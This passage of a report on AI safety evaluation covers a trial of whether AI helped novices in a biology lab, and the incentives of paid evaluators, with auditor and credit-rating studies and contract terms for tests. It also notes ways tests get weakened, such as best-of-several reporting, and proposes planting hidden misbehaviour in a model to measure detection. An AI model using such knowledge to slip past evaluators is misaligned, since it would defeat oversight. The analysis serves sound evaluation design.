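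The forecasters' estimates also converged. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and Parry and colleagues found a notably narrower range in the second. Agreement is valuable in itself when an evaluator and a developer disagree about deployment only because their priors differ. But the convergence cannot all be attributed to the trial, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by the second survey. The respondents also weren't the people who decide on safeguards, and nobody has published a similar survey of decision-makers at the AI companies.

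Respondents also said what they would estimate the outbreak risk to be if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, so a large positive result would have moved opinion much further than the null result did.

### Which decisions the trial could have changed

The trial came too late to affect the original release of any model it tested. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants could use them from then on. By publication, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

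The trial could still have affected safeguards. Anthropic, the easiest developer to follow here, had switched on its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began. That September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) disclosed that the company was co-sponsoring the trial through the Frontier Model Forum and expected the results to be important to its risk assessment. Six days after the trial was published, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described the evidence as still ambiguous, "especially because the studies take long enough that more powerful models are available" when they finish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.6 and lighter ones on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

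A null result could have led Anthropic to relax its protections, which sometimes block harmless questions. That would have been a mistake, because the trial was so small and newer models were already on sale, and there is no sign that the company considered it. A large positive result would have been more useful, because it might have persuaded Anthropic to extend the stricter protections to models such as Sonnet 4, or pushed other developers to adopt similar ones. Most of the trial's value lay in the chance of such a result, which did not occur. This is common for safety tests and does not mean that the trial should not have been run.

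Even a positive result would not have shown a developer how much its own model had helped. Participants could switch freely among three companies' models, so the trial measured the models' combined effect, and each company could have argued that its rivals' models were responsible. The design suits a decision that the industry or a government makes about all models at once. To inform a decision about one model, Active Site would have needed a separate group of participants for that model, and so more participants overall.

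### Lessons from running the trial

According to the METR essay, a company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A trial like this one runs for many weeks after months of preparation, so running one for every release is impractical. By the essay's count, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The essay proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests that developers run on each new model are good guides to real ability.

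This would work only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after release and the extra risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot tighten its safeguards later, because anyone can download and alter the model, so it needs the evidence before release.

Staffing limited the trial more than money did. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. By the essay's estimates, two well-known sets of written biology questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial's $1.9 million is not unusually high. Most of the cost is fixed, and adding another AI model for existing participants to use is cheap. The author has an interest in making this argument, since the essay also advertises jobs at Active Site, but it is plausible. It implies that a funder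 should pay to keep a trained team together between trials, since a new team would have to repeat much of that year's work.

The essay also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and to consider which results would trigger their use. Filters that detect dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts building them only after a bad result must either delay a release or run the risk in the meantime. A developer is also more likely to act on the result if it chooses the triggers in advance, and an evaluator can ask for such triggers as a contract term. Nobody appears to have published triggers for this trial. If a developer had committed beforehand to, say, stricter protections if AI doubled the completion rate, the power calculation would have shown during planning how much depended on the assumed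 18.8%.

Finally, the trial may understate what AI can do for a determined person. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs can help a model work out what went wrong in an experiment. The trial also tested only novices, so it does not show whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. According to the essay, that will probably be much harder to study, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

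### Cheaper and later studies

A much smaller study may have had more influence on a decision. Anthropic tested how well people could plan to obtain biological weapons, and the results helped to prompt the protections on Claude Opus 4. The trial used groups of eight to ten people for up to two days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), so it was quick enough to fit into a release schedule. Its small size was also less of a problem because Anthropic's policy was to add protections once it could not rule out the danger. A small study can be enough to raise that doubt, although settling it takes a large one. The trial's weakness, as Anthropic acknowledged, is that a good plan on paper may fail in the laboratory.

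Small studies of practical work have been less useful. Anthropic's own laboratory experiment in 2024 had eight participants and could not have justified adding or removing a safeguard, though its results encouraged the company to support a larger trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and warns that even such studies can take months to plan and run. Pilots like these are most useful for designing a bigger trial. A larger pilot might have shown Active Site how few people would finish.

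The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains a stronger result on a narrower question. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). This could support a decision to filter detailed instructions. It doesn't contradict the Active Site trial, in which many novices got further with AI but very few finished. In the institute's internal laboratory studies, though, people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task.

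Only automated tests can easily keep up with model releases. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. A test like this can show a developer when a model has improved enough to need a slower study, but it doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models soon reach the top scores on such tests, so the actual risk remains uncertain. It concludes that Anthropic was largely justified in adding its protections given this uncertainty.

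Developers have relied on small panels for decisions about expert users. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that this conclusion rested mainly on tests by human experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The panels could have changed the release decision, but nobody knows how often so few experts would miss a real danger. The question has also become more pressing. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic considers its 2025 models to have been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it considers the evidence no longer certain for its current models.

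The cheapest addition reused Active Site's data. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis of the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group were counted as passing an early planning step. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them had a workable plan going into their last attempt. Twelve of the 56 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% among people with a workable plan, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

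This reanalysis matters for safeguards because it weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to current models. It also strengthens the case for a repeat, which Active Site commits to carrying out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A repeat with the same design would probably disappoint again. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete all the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, and a trial of the original size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting even the second figure. Individual tasks offer a better measure. In growing cells, where 55% of the internet group succeeded, a trial of the same size could reliably detect a rise to about 74%. Success at one task is a less direct sign of danger than completing all the core tasks, so the evaluator and the developer would need to agree beforehand how to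 respond to such a rise.

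## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses the test

So far, the evaluator in the running example has had a stake in whether a released model turns out to be safe. A charity or a government institute may have similar motives. A company funded by fees earns the same fee whether its study prevents a disaster, changes nothing or, as in Case B, leads to dangerous releases. Its future income depends on whether the client hires it again.

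### What an unwelcome result costs the evaluator

This incentive can be strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's future business is worth 20 to a fee-earning evaluator, and that the developer returns 90% of the time after a clear result but only 50% of the time after a flag. In Case A, the usual test (s = 0.8, f = 0.1) has flagged a model. The evaluator can expect 10 from future business if it reports the flag, or 18 if it reports a clear result instead and nobody finds out.

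Fear of exposure only weakly deters an evaluator from hiding a flag, because a flagged model is dangerous only 47% of the time and releasing a safe model doesn't expose the evaluator. Even if exposure would lose the evaluator all of this client's business, it profits from hiding the flag unless more than about 94% of dangerous releases lead to exposure. An evaluator with the payoffs in the running example has no incentive to hide the flag, since stopping a flagged model saves it about 89 on average.

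A paid evaluator can please its client by falsifying results, but it can also do so without making a false statement, by proposing an easier test or by ending its search for problems early.

### Honest parties can want different tests

Even if nobody cheats, the two parties may disagree about which test to run. In Case A, if the developer acts on a test's flags, the test is worth 20s − 9f to the evaluator and 4s − 9f to the developer. The table compares the usual test with the more sensitive test described earlier, which raises more false alarms.

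| Test | Case A: evaluator | Case A: developer | Case B: evaluator | Case B: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 15.1 | 2.3 | −5.7 | 3.9 |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.3 | 16.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

In Case A, the evaluator gains 1.2 from switching to the second test and the developer loses 1.2, so neither could pay the other to accept its preferred test and still come out ahead. If each test costs 2 and the developer pays, it will buy the first test and refuse the second. An evaluator that insists on the second, more sensitive test therefore needs another source of funding.

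In Case B, both parties prefer the second test. Dangerous models are three times as common there, so even the developer would accept many more false alarms to avoid missing them. An evaluator negotiating over a test should therefore expect the most resistance when the developer thinks its model is probably safe.

### Choosing what somebody else learns

A party that chooses the test can gain a great deal when someone else acts on the result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 if an investigation reveals the whole truth.

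The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor reports every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this kind of persuasion works whenever the decision-maker would not already do what the other party wants and a slight change in belief would not alter the decision.

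An AI developer could be in the prosecutor's position if a regulator had to approve each release. Suppose the regulator has the evaluator's payoffs, the prior probability of danger is 0.1 as in Case A, and the developer profits from every release, even a dangerous one. Of a thousand models, the developer would want a test that clears all 900 safe ones and 45 of the 100 dangerous ones. A cleared model then has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, the highest the regulator will accept. The regulator gains 9,000 from the safe releases and loses 9,000 from the dangerous ones, so the test is worth nothing to it. A perfect test would be worth 9 per model.

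Developers can't tune a test this finely, but they can decide which dangers the evaluator looks for, and leaving one out lowers s in much the same way. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the method to tests whose cost rises with the amount of uncertainty they remove.

A developer that runs a test only to guide its own decision has no reason to mislead itself. A developer benefits from a lenient test only when a regulator, a customer or the public will also rely on the result.

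### Certifiers that reveal little

An evaluator may also be able to choose how much of a result to disclose. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studies certifiers that learn the quality of a seller's product and then decide what to tell buyers. In the settings Lizzeri considers, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether the product meets some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

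To see why, suppose that products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. If the certifier sells a bare label to anyone who pays, and buyers assume that unlabelled products are worthless, then buyers will pay the average value of 50 for a labelled product, and every seller will pay a fee of almost 50. If the certifier instead published exact values, and buyers paid the average value of uncertified products for any product without a certificate, only sellers with good products would pay. The certifier's best fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of 12.5 per product.

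Pass-or-fail labels are common. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety, usually keep the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use.

The result changes when sellers can improve their products, as AI developers can. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier must then reveal something, or producers have no reason to invest in quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), the certifier raises quality, but by less than fully informed buyers would.

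Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But the certifiers in that model keep to the disclosure rules they announce. If certifiers can make up results, competition may reward the most lenient one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking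 all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
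- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% were in that range when measured again. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

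The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors signing up.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly through cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so more truthful reports changed behaviour only where plants had reason to fear a penalty.

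Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

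If auditors never invented a violation, they caught about 35% of excessive readings under the old system and 86% under the new one. Applied roughly to the running example, this improvement would raise the value to the evaluator of a test with no false alarms from 7 to about 17 in Case A. In Case B, it would turn a value of zero into a loss of 1.4, because even honest auditing can produce false reassurance.

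### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies once charged investors for bond ratings and later charged the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, examine Standard & Poor's 1974 switch. According to their summary of the study, its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier, so Moody's ratings of the same bonds serve as a benchmark.

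While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, either because they were of lower quality or because they were likely to bring in higher fees. A general improvement in the economy would not explain this pattern, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

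Bonsall (2014), however, in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the rise in ratings as a sign that they had become more informative. After the switch to issuer payment, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall argues that a contract with an issuer should give an agency more private information about the company.

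Both effects could occur in AI. A developer that pays for a study may discourage unwelcome findings, but it may also give the evaluator more time, internal records and access to the model's workings. Leniency lowers s and better access raises it, so who pays does not by itself determine how good the test will be. Ideally, the evaluator would have outside funding and access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad result.

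### How far the evidence applies to AI

The Gujarat auditors wrote for a regulator that could close a plant, so the plants had a strong reason to want false reports. An AI developer that commissions a study only for its own use has much less reason to want a false result. Its position is closer to the plants' when it will cite the study to regulators or customers. The fall in pollution is harder to generalize to AI than the improvement in honesty, because it depended on the regulator's power to punish.

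Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served the plants, all trained to take the same standard measurements, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. There may be only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and many specialise. A group that tests models' knowledge of biology cannot simply take over a study of whether a model sabotages its overseers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, recommend accreditation and a broker to match evaluators with AI companies. A broker could choose the evaluator instead of the developer, even where there are too few evaluators for random assignment.

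A second team can repeat an AI evaluation at little cost by running the same prompts on the same version of the model, which would expose invented or careless results. But no instrument measures a model's danger as directly as a probe measures particles in a chimney, and if both teams use a poor method, their results may agree and both be wrong.

One way round this is to create a case with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the party that hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In AI, a funder could ask a developer to train a harmless kind of hidden misbehaviour into a model and see how often evaluators find it. The funder could then base accuracy pay on this rough estimate of s. The estimate would be too high if planted faults were easier to find than natural ones.

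Some AI evaluators are charities funded by donations. They don't rely on fees from the developer, but they still depend on it for access to unreleased models, which they need to do their work. The earlier calculation about hiding a flag applies to such a charity if we replace future fees with future access. A charity that cares about the outcome has more reason to risk losing access, but it may still soften a report to keep it. Donors can also have preferences about results. No study comparable to the Gujarat experiment has measured how any of these pressures affect AI evaluations.

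### Paying for catches or for not missing

If a government, rather than the developer, funded evaluators, it would have to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must hire a private regulator and the government sets the regulators' incentives. A diligent regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, at a net cost of 1, while a lax one catches none and breaks even. Companies know how diligent their regulator is before deciding whether to take precautions.

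The model compares two ways for the government to pay a regulator. Under a *bounty*, the government pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a *vigilant incentive*, it always pays, but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Suppose companies behave safely only under a diligent regulator, and the payment is 1.2.

| Regulator | Payoff under a bounty | Payoff under a vigilant incentive |
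|---|---|---|
| Diligent | −1 | 0.2 |
| Lax | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a diligent regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has nobody to catch. It stops investing, and the companies go back to taking risks. The vigilant incentive rewards the regulator for deterrence as well as for detection. In general, it makes diligence worthwhile if the payment g satisfies

g > (cost of diligence) / (1 − q²)

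where q is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete under each regulator, which keeps its money only if it catches both when both are unsafe.

The payment can be too large. If g exceeds about 2.8 in this example, regulators stay diligent even where companies take risks regardless. This can slow work that society would prefer to go ahead, although Bova and colleagues are less concerned about this when AI could do great harm to outsiders. Even with a well-chosen payment, some regulators in their simulations become complacent and unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

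The scheme also requires the government to discover what the regulators missed. The accuracy pay in Gujarat is the closest thing to a field test. Auditors earned the bonus when their readings matched repeat measurements, whether the plant was clean or dirty, and reporting appears to have improved. But the researchers could repeat the measurements within days, whereas a miss in AI may be discovered only after a disaster, or never.

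### Publicity and alarming results

Bova and colleagues warn that reputation can work as a hidden bounty if evaluators win trust and future work by catching unsafe companies. A bounty also tempts evaluators to exaggerate. Leicht similarly argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the press and social media reward frightening findings about what a model can do. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in half of them, so evaluators gain little from measuring the rate carefully. Leicht adds that developers can benefit from such findings too, because a dangerous ability suggests a powerful product.

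Leicht also points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with organisations that campaign for more evaluations, which makes the evaluators easy for opponents to criticise. The shared funding is a conflict of interest even if every result is correct, so supporting evaluators through donations does not remove the problem.

In Case A, an evaluator that wanted to flag as many models as possible and still have the developer heed the flags would choose a test with s = 1 and f = 0.44. It would flag half of all models, and four in five of the flagged models would be safe. To an evaluator with the usual payoffs, this test would be worth 16, compared with 20 for a perfect test. It would be worth nothing to the developer, who would ignore the flags if there were any more false alarms. Leicht similarly worries that repeated alarms with no visible consequence will give people a reason to dismiss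 later ones.

Several points weaken the charge that evaluators seek alarm. Leicht concedes that much of the problem lies with the media, politics and commercial interests. Evaluators also publish reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute reported finding no sabotage of safety research in four models, and Active Site published a costly trial that found no significant effect. A developer that complains about alarmism may also just have a lower tolerance for false alarms. These points don't refute the charge, however, because nobody has counted how many reassuring results stay unpublished.

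Leicht proposes that government institutes and civil society groups hire commercial evaluators with fewer ties to a cause. The most important difference from the old system in Gujarat is that the company being evaluated would not choose or pay the evaluator.

### A simulated evaluator that sells its services

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate what happens when an evaluator becomes a business that depends on the companies it tests. Six imaginary AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds. A company that pays a fee can submit its model several times, keep the best score, and get early information about how new tests are scored.

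Dave and colleagues ran 30 simulations in which companies followed fixed rules and only two in which language models made the companies' decisions. With fixed rules, the market became more concentrated, though the effect could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20). In the two runs with language models, it became less concentrated. The company that gained most in those runs also cut the share of its budget that it spent on safety. The gap between published scores and what users actually received grew in both runs, by about 0.01 on average. Two runs cannot establish any of these effects, and Dave and colleagues present them only as possibilities to investigate.

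The rules would at least lead one to expect the wider gap. If scores vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts exceeds the average by up to σ√(2 ln N), or about two standard deviations for ten attempts. Companies do make repeated attempts. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

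Repeated attempts would do more damage in a safety test. Suppose a developer may take the usual test three times, with independent errors, and report only the best result. A dangerous model is flagged only if it fails all three times, so s falls from 0.8 to about 0.51. If the developer also bases its decision on the best result, the test's value to the evaluator in Case A drops from 15.1 to 10.2, and the loss in Case B grows from 5.7 to 22.3. The developer loses too, since it throws away information it could have used. It would gain from the extra attempts only if it needed a clear result to show to somebody else.

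## Contract terms that change what a test is worth

A contract signed before a study begins can forbid a developer from taking a test three times and reporting only the best result. It can also specify what the developer will do with the result, who else will see it, how much access the evaluator gets, and who pays if the model causes harm. These terms affect different parts of the earlier formula for the test's value to the evaluator.

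Guarantees of access and independence change both the probability of each result, P(x), and how informative each result is. Decision clauses and penalties change what the developer does after a result, d(x). A penalty can also change what the developer does with an untested model, d₀.

### Decision clauses

A decision clause fixes in advance what the developer will do after each test result. The best clause for the evaluator allows deployment only if the probability of danger after the test is below the evaluator's own threshold of 4.8%. The developer then does what the evaluator would have done, so no incompatibility cost remains once the test is run.

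In Case B, where the developer would hold back an untested model, a model that passes the usual test (s = 0.8, f = 0.1) still has an 8.7% chance of being dangerous, so the clause forbids its release. The evaluator gets 0 instead of losing 5.7. If s is 0.95, the chance is only 2.3%, so the clause allows the release and the evaluator keeps its gain of 3.3.

| Sensitivity (Case B) | Evaluator, no clause | Evaluator, with clause | Developer, no clause | Developer, with clause |
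|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −17.7 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −5.7 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The developer has good reason to resist the clause, which costs it 3.9 per model at s = 0.8. The evaluator saves more than that, so it could in principle pay the developer to agree. But paying developers to hold models back gives them a reason to threaten releases they would not otherwise have planned.

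A more accurate test is a better thing to offer in return for the clause. The developer gets 5.7 from the s = 0.95 test with the clause, compared with 3.9 from the s = 0.8 test without it. At the invented prices used earlier, the upgrade costs 4 and improves the evaluator's position by 9, so the evaluator could pay for the upgrade if the developer accepts the clause. If the better test is as accurate as promised, the developer would not want to do anything the clause forbids.

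As a middle option, the contract could allow release after a clear result only if the model is monitored afterward. Suppose this monitoring would halve the harm to the public from a dangerous model but leave the developer's own loss at 40. The clause would then turn the evaluator's loss of 5.7 at s = 0.8 into a gain of 0.3, and the developer would keep its 3.9, minus the cost of the monitoring.

In Case A, where the developer would release an untested model, a decision clause helps mainly by making the developer more likely to heed a flag. The test is worth 15.1r to the evaluator, where r is the probability that the developer heeds the result. The developer also gains 2.3 per model from heeding flags, so its managers may welcome a clause that stops a product team from overriding a flag under deadline pressure. They would not welcome the strict version of the clause if the test were weak.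 If s were 0.5, even a cleared model would be too risky for the evaluator, and the developer would have to give up releases that it values at 5 per model.

Nobody can observe a probability of danger, so such a clause has to use a score or a number of failures instead, and parties with different priors will disagree about where to set it. The clause can also fail if the test is worse than the parties think. If they believe s is 0.95 but it is really 0.5, the clause permits the release of cleared models in Case B and the evaluator loses 23.7. A clause about public release may also leave the developer free to use the model internally.

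Finally, the developer may break the clause. In Case B with the usual test, it expects to gain about 5.7 from each cleared model it releases, so the agreed damages for a breach must exceed that.

### Escalation when the developer will not bind itself

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends terms for studies in which outside evaluators have access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. The terms do not include a decision clause, but a named senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response to the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also publish a list of the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out and its reasons for declining the rest.

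These terms work by raising r. Suppose that in Case A managers act on half of all flags, and that the board would act on half of the flags they ignore. Escalation then raises r from 0.5 to 0.75, and the test's value to the evaluator from about 7.6 to 11.3. If the board always sides with management, r stays at 0.5.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to report the most serious cases to a government body. They accept that this may make developers less willing to take part, and that such an arrangement may be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary.

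### Refusing to run the test

An evaluator that cannot get acceptable terms can decline the work. In Case B this keeps its payoff at 0, but only if nobody else runs the test. If another evaluator would run the same test on the same terms, refusing saves only the cost of the study, because the developer still sees a clear result and deploys.

Refusing can make things worse if the replacement is less careful. Suppose the evaluator could run the usual test at a cost of 4, for a total loss of 9.7. If it refuses, somebody else may run a test with s = 0.6, which would give the evaluator a loss of 17.7. The evaluator should then accept the work if it thinks the weaker test is more than about 55% likely to go ahead. If it can run the s = 0.95 test at a cost of 8, this threshold falls to about 27%.

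Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same terms. Brundage and colleagues favour standard terms of engagement partly because they make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms would not stop a developer from running a weak test itself and treating the result as reassurance. In Case A, refusal is a mistake, because the developer releases the model untested and the evaluator forgoes a gain of 15.1.

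### Penalties for harm

A penalty or legal liability for harm leaves the decision with the developer but makes a dangerous release more expensive. With the usual test in Case B, the developer holds back cleared models only if each dangerous release would cost it more than 105. It already bears a cost of 40, so the penalty must be more than 65.

The penalty needed depends on the test. The table gives the value of three tests to the evaluator in Case B, all with f = 0.1.

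| Developer's total loss from a dangerous release | s = 0.8 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −5.7 | −2.7 | 3.3 |
| 110 | 0 | −2.7 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total loss of 110 is enough to prevent false reassurance from the weakest of these tests but not from the slightly better one, because a more accurate test makes the developer more confident. A total loss of 450 is so large that the developer holds back even models that the best test has cleared, and the evaluator loses the benefit of safe releases. Only a total loss of 200, the full harm as the evaluator counts it, works for every test, because it gives the developer and the evaluator the same threshold.

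Full liability would also change Case A. A developer that stood to lose 200 would choose to hold back untested models, so the test would be worth only 4.1 to the evaluator. The test's value to the developer would rise from 2.3 to 4.1, so the developer would be willing to buy a test that costs 4.

Courts would have to connect the harm to the model. If they did so only half the time, the penalty would need to exceed 130 instead of 65. A developer also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability works least well for the largest disasters.

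*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) explains why the trigger for the penalty matters. In its model, a vendor sells an AI system to a business customer and chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much harm to prevent. If the regulator can punish the vendor only when somebody produces evidence, the vendor makes the system just auditable enough to meet the customer's purchasing requirements. A customer that would find it costly to switch suppliers gains less from evidence of harm, so it monitors less, and the vendor then does less to prevent harm.

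In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. When the customer is heavily locked in and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 0.37. A penalty tied directly to harm adds to the vendor's incentive however little evidence the vendor lets others collect. By the model's equations, such a penalty would need to be about 42% as large as the evidence-based one to eliminate the harm. Independent audit rights can do the same, but Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become ceremonial because auditors and companies may both benefit from appearing rigorous. The example's numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real market.

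European law does not yet provide a penalty of this kind. Burnat and Davidson report that the EU formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

Liability can also discourage testing. Where liability depends on fault, a developer that released a model after an evaluator flagged a danger will look worse in court than one that never commissioned a test. Charnock and colleagues mention a US court order that forced Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. They suggest that evaluators agree to tell the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. Liability without fault would give developers less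 reason to avoid testing, because they would pay for the harm whether or not they had known of the danger.

### Guarantees of quality

A minimum-quality clause improves the test without changing the developer's decision rule. In Case B with f = 0.1, the evaluator loses whenever the sensitivity s is between 0.475 and 0.895, so the clause should guarantee a sensitivity above 0.895.

Contracts more often specify what the evaluator will receive than how accurate the test must be. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper on dangerous capability tests could serve as a template.

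| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | The developer's basic instructions to the model, a list of safeguards and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind its word choices | Also a detailed description of how the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
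| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update and AL2 for a model with a significant jump in ability. They suggest AL3 for a model with a larger jump when deployment depends on the evaluation, as in Case B. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 on a model with private weights.

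One kind of access can partly make up for another. In a short study, for example, an evaluator can learn more from fewer samples by seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers, which makes the results less noisy. But extra information is of little use without time to read it, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find from prompts alone, no matter how much the evaluator knows about the training data.

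Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for audits of whole companies, with rough prices. An audit at the lowest level usually takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. It can find dangers that standard tests reveal, but the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the next level, an audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use, so they can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not determined concealment. The top two levels involve continuous oversight and could cost several million dollars a year.

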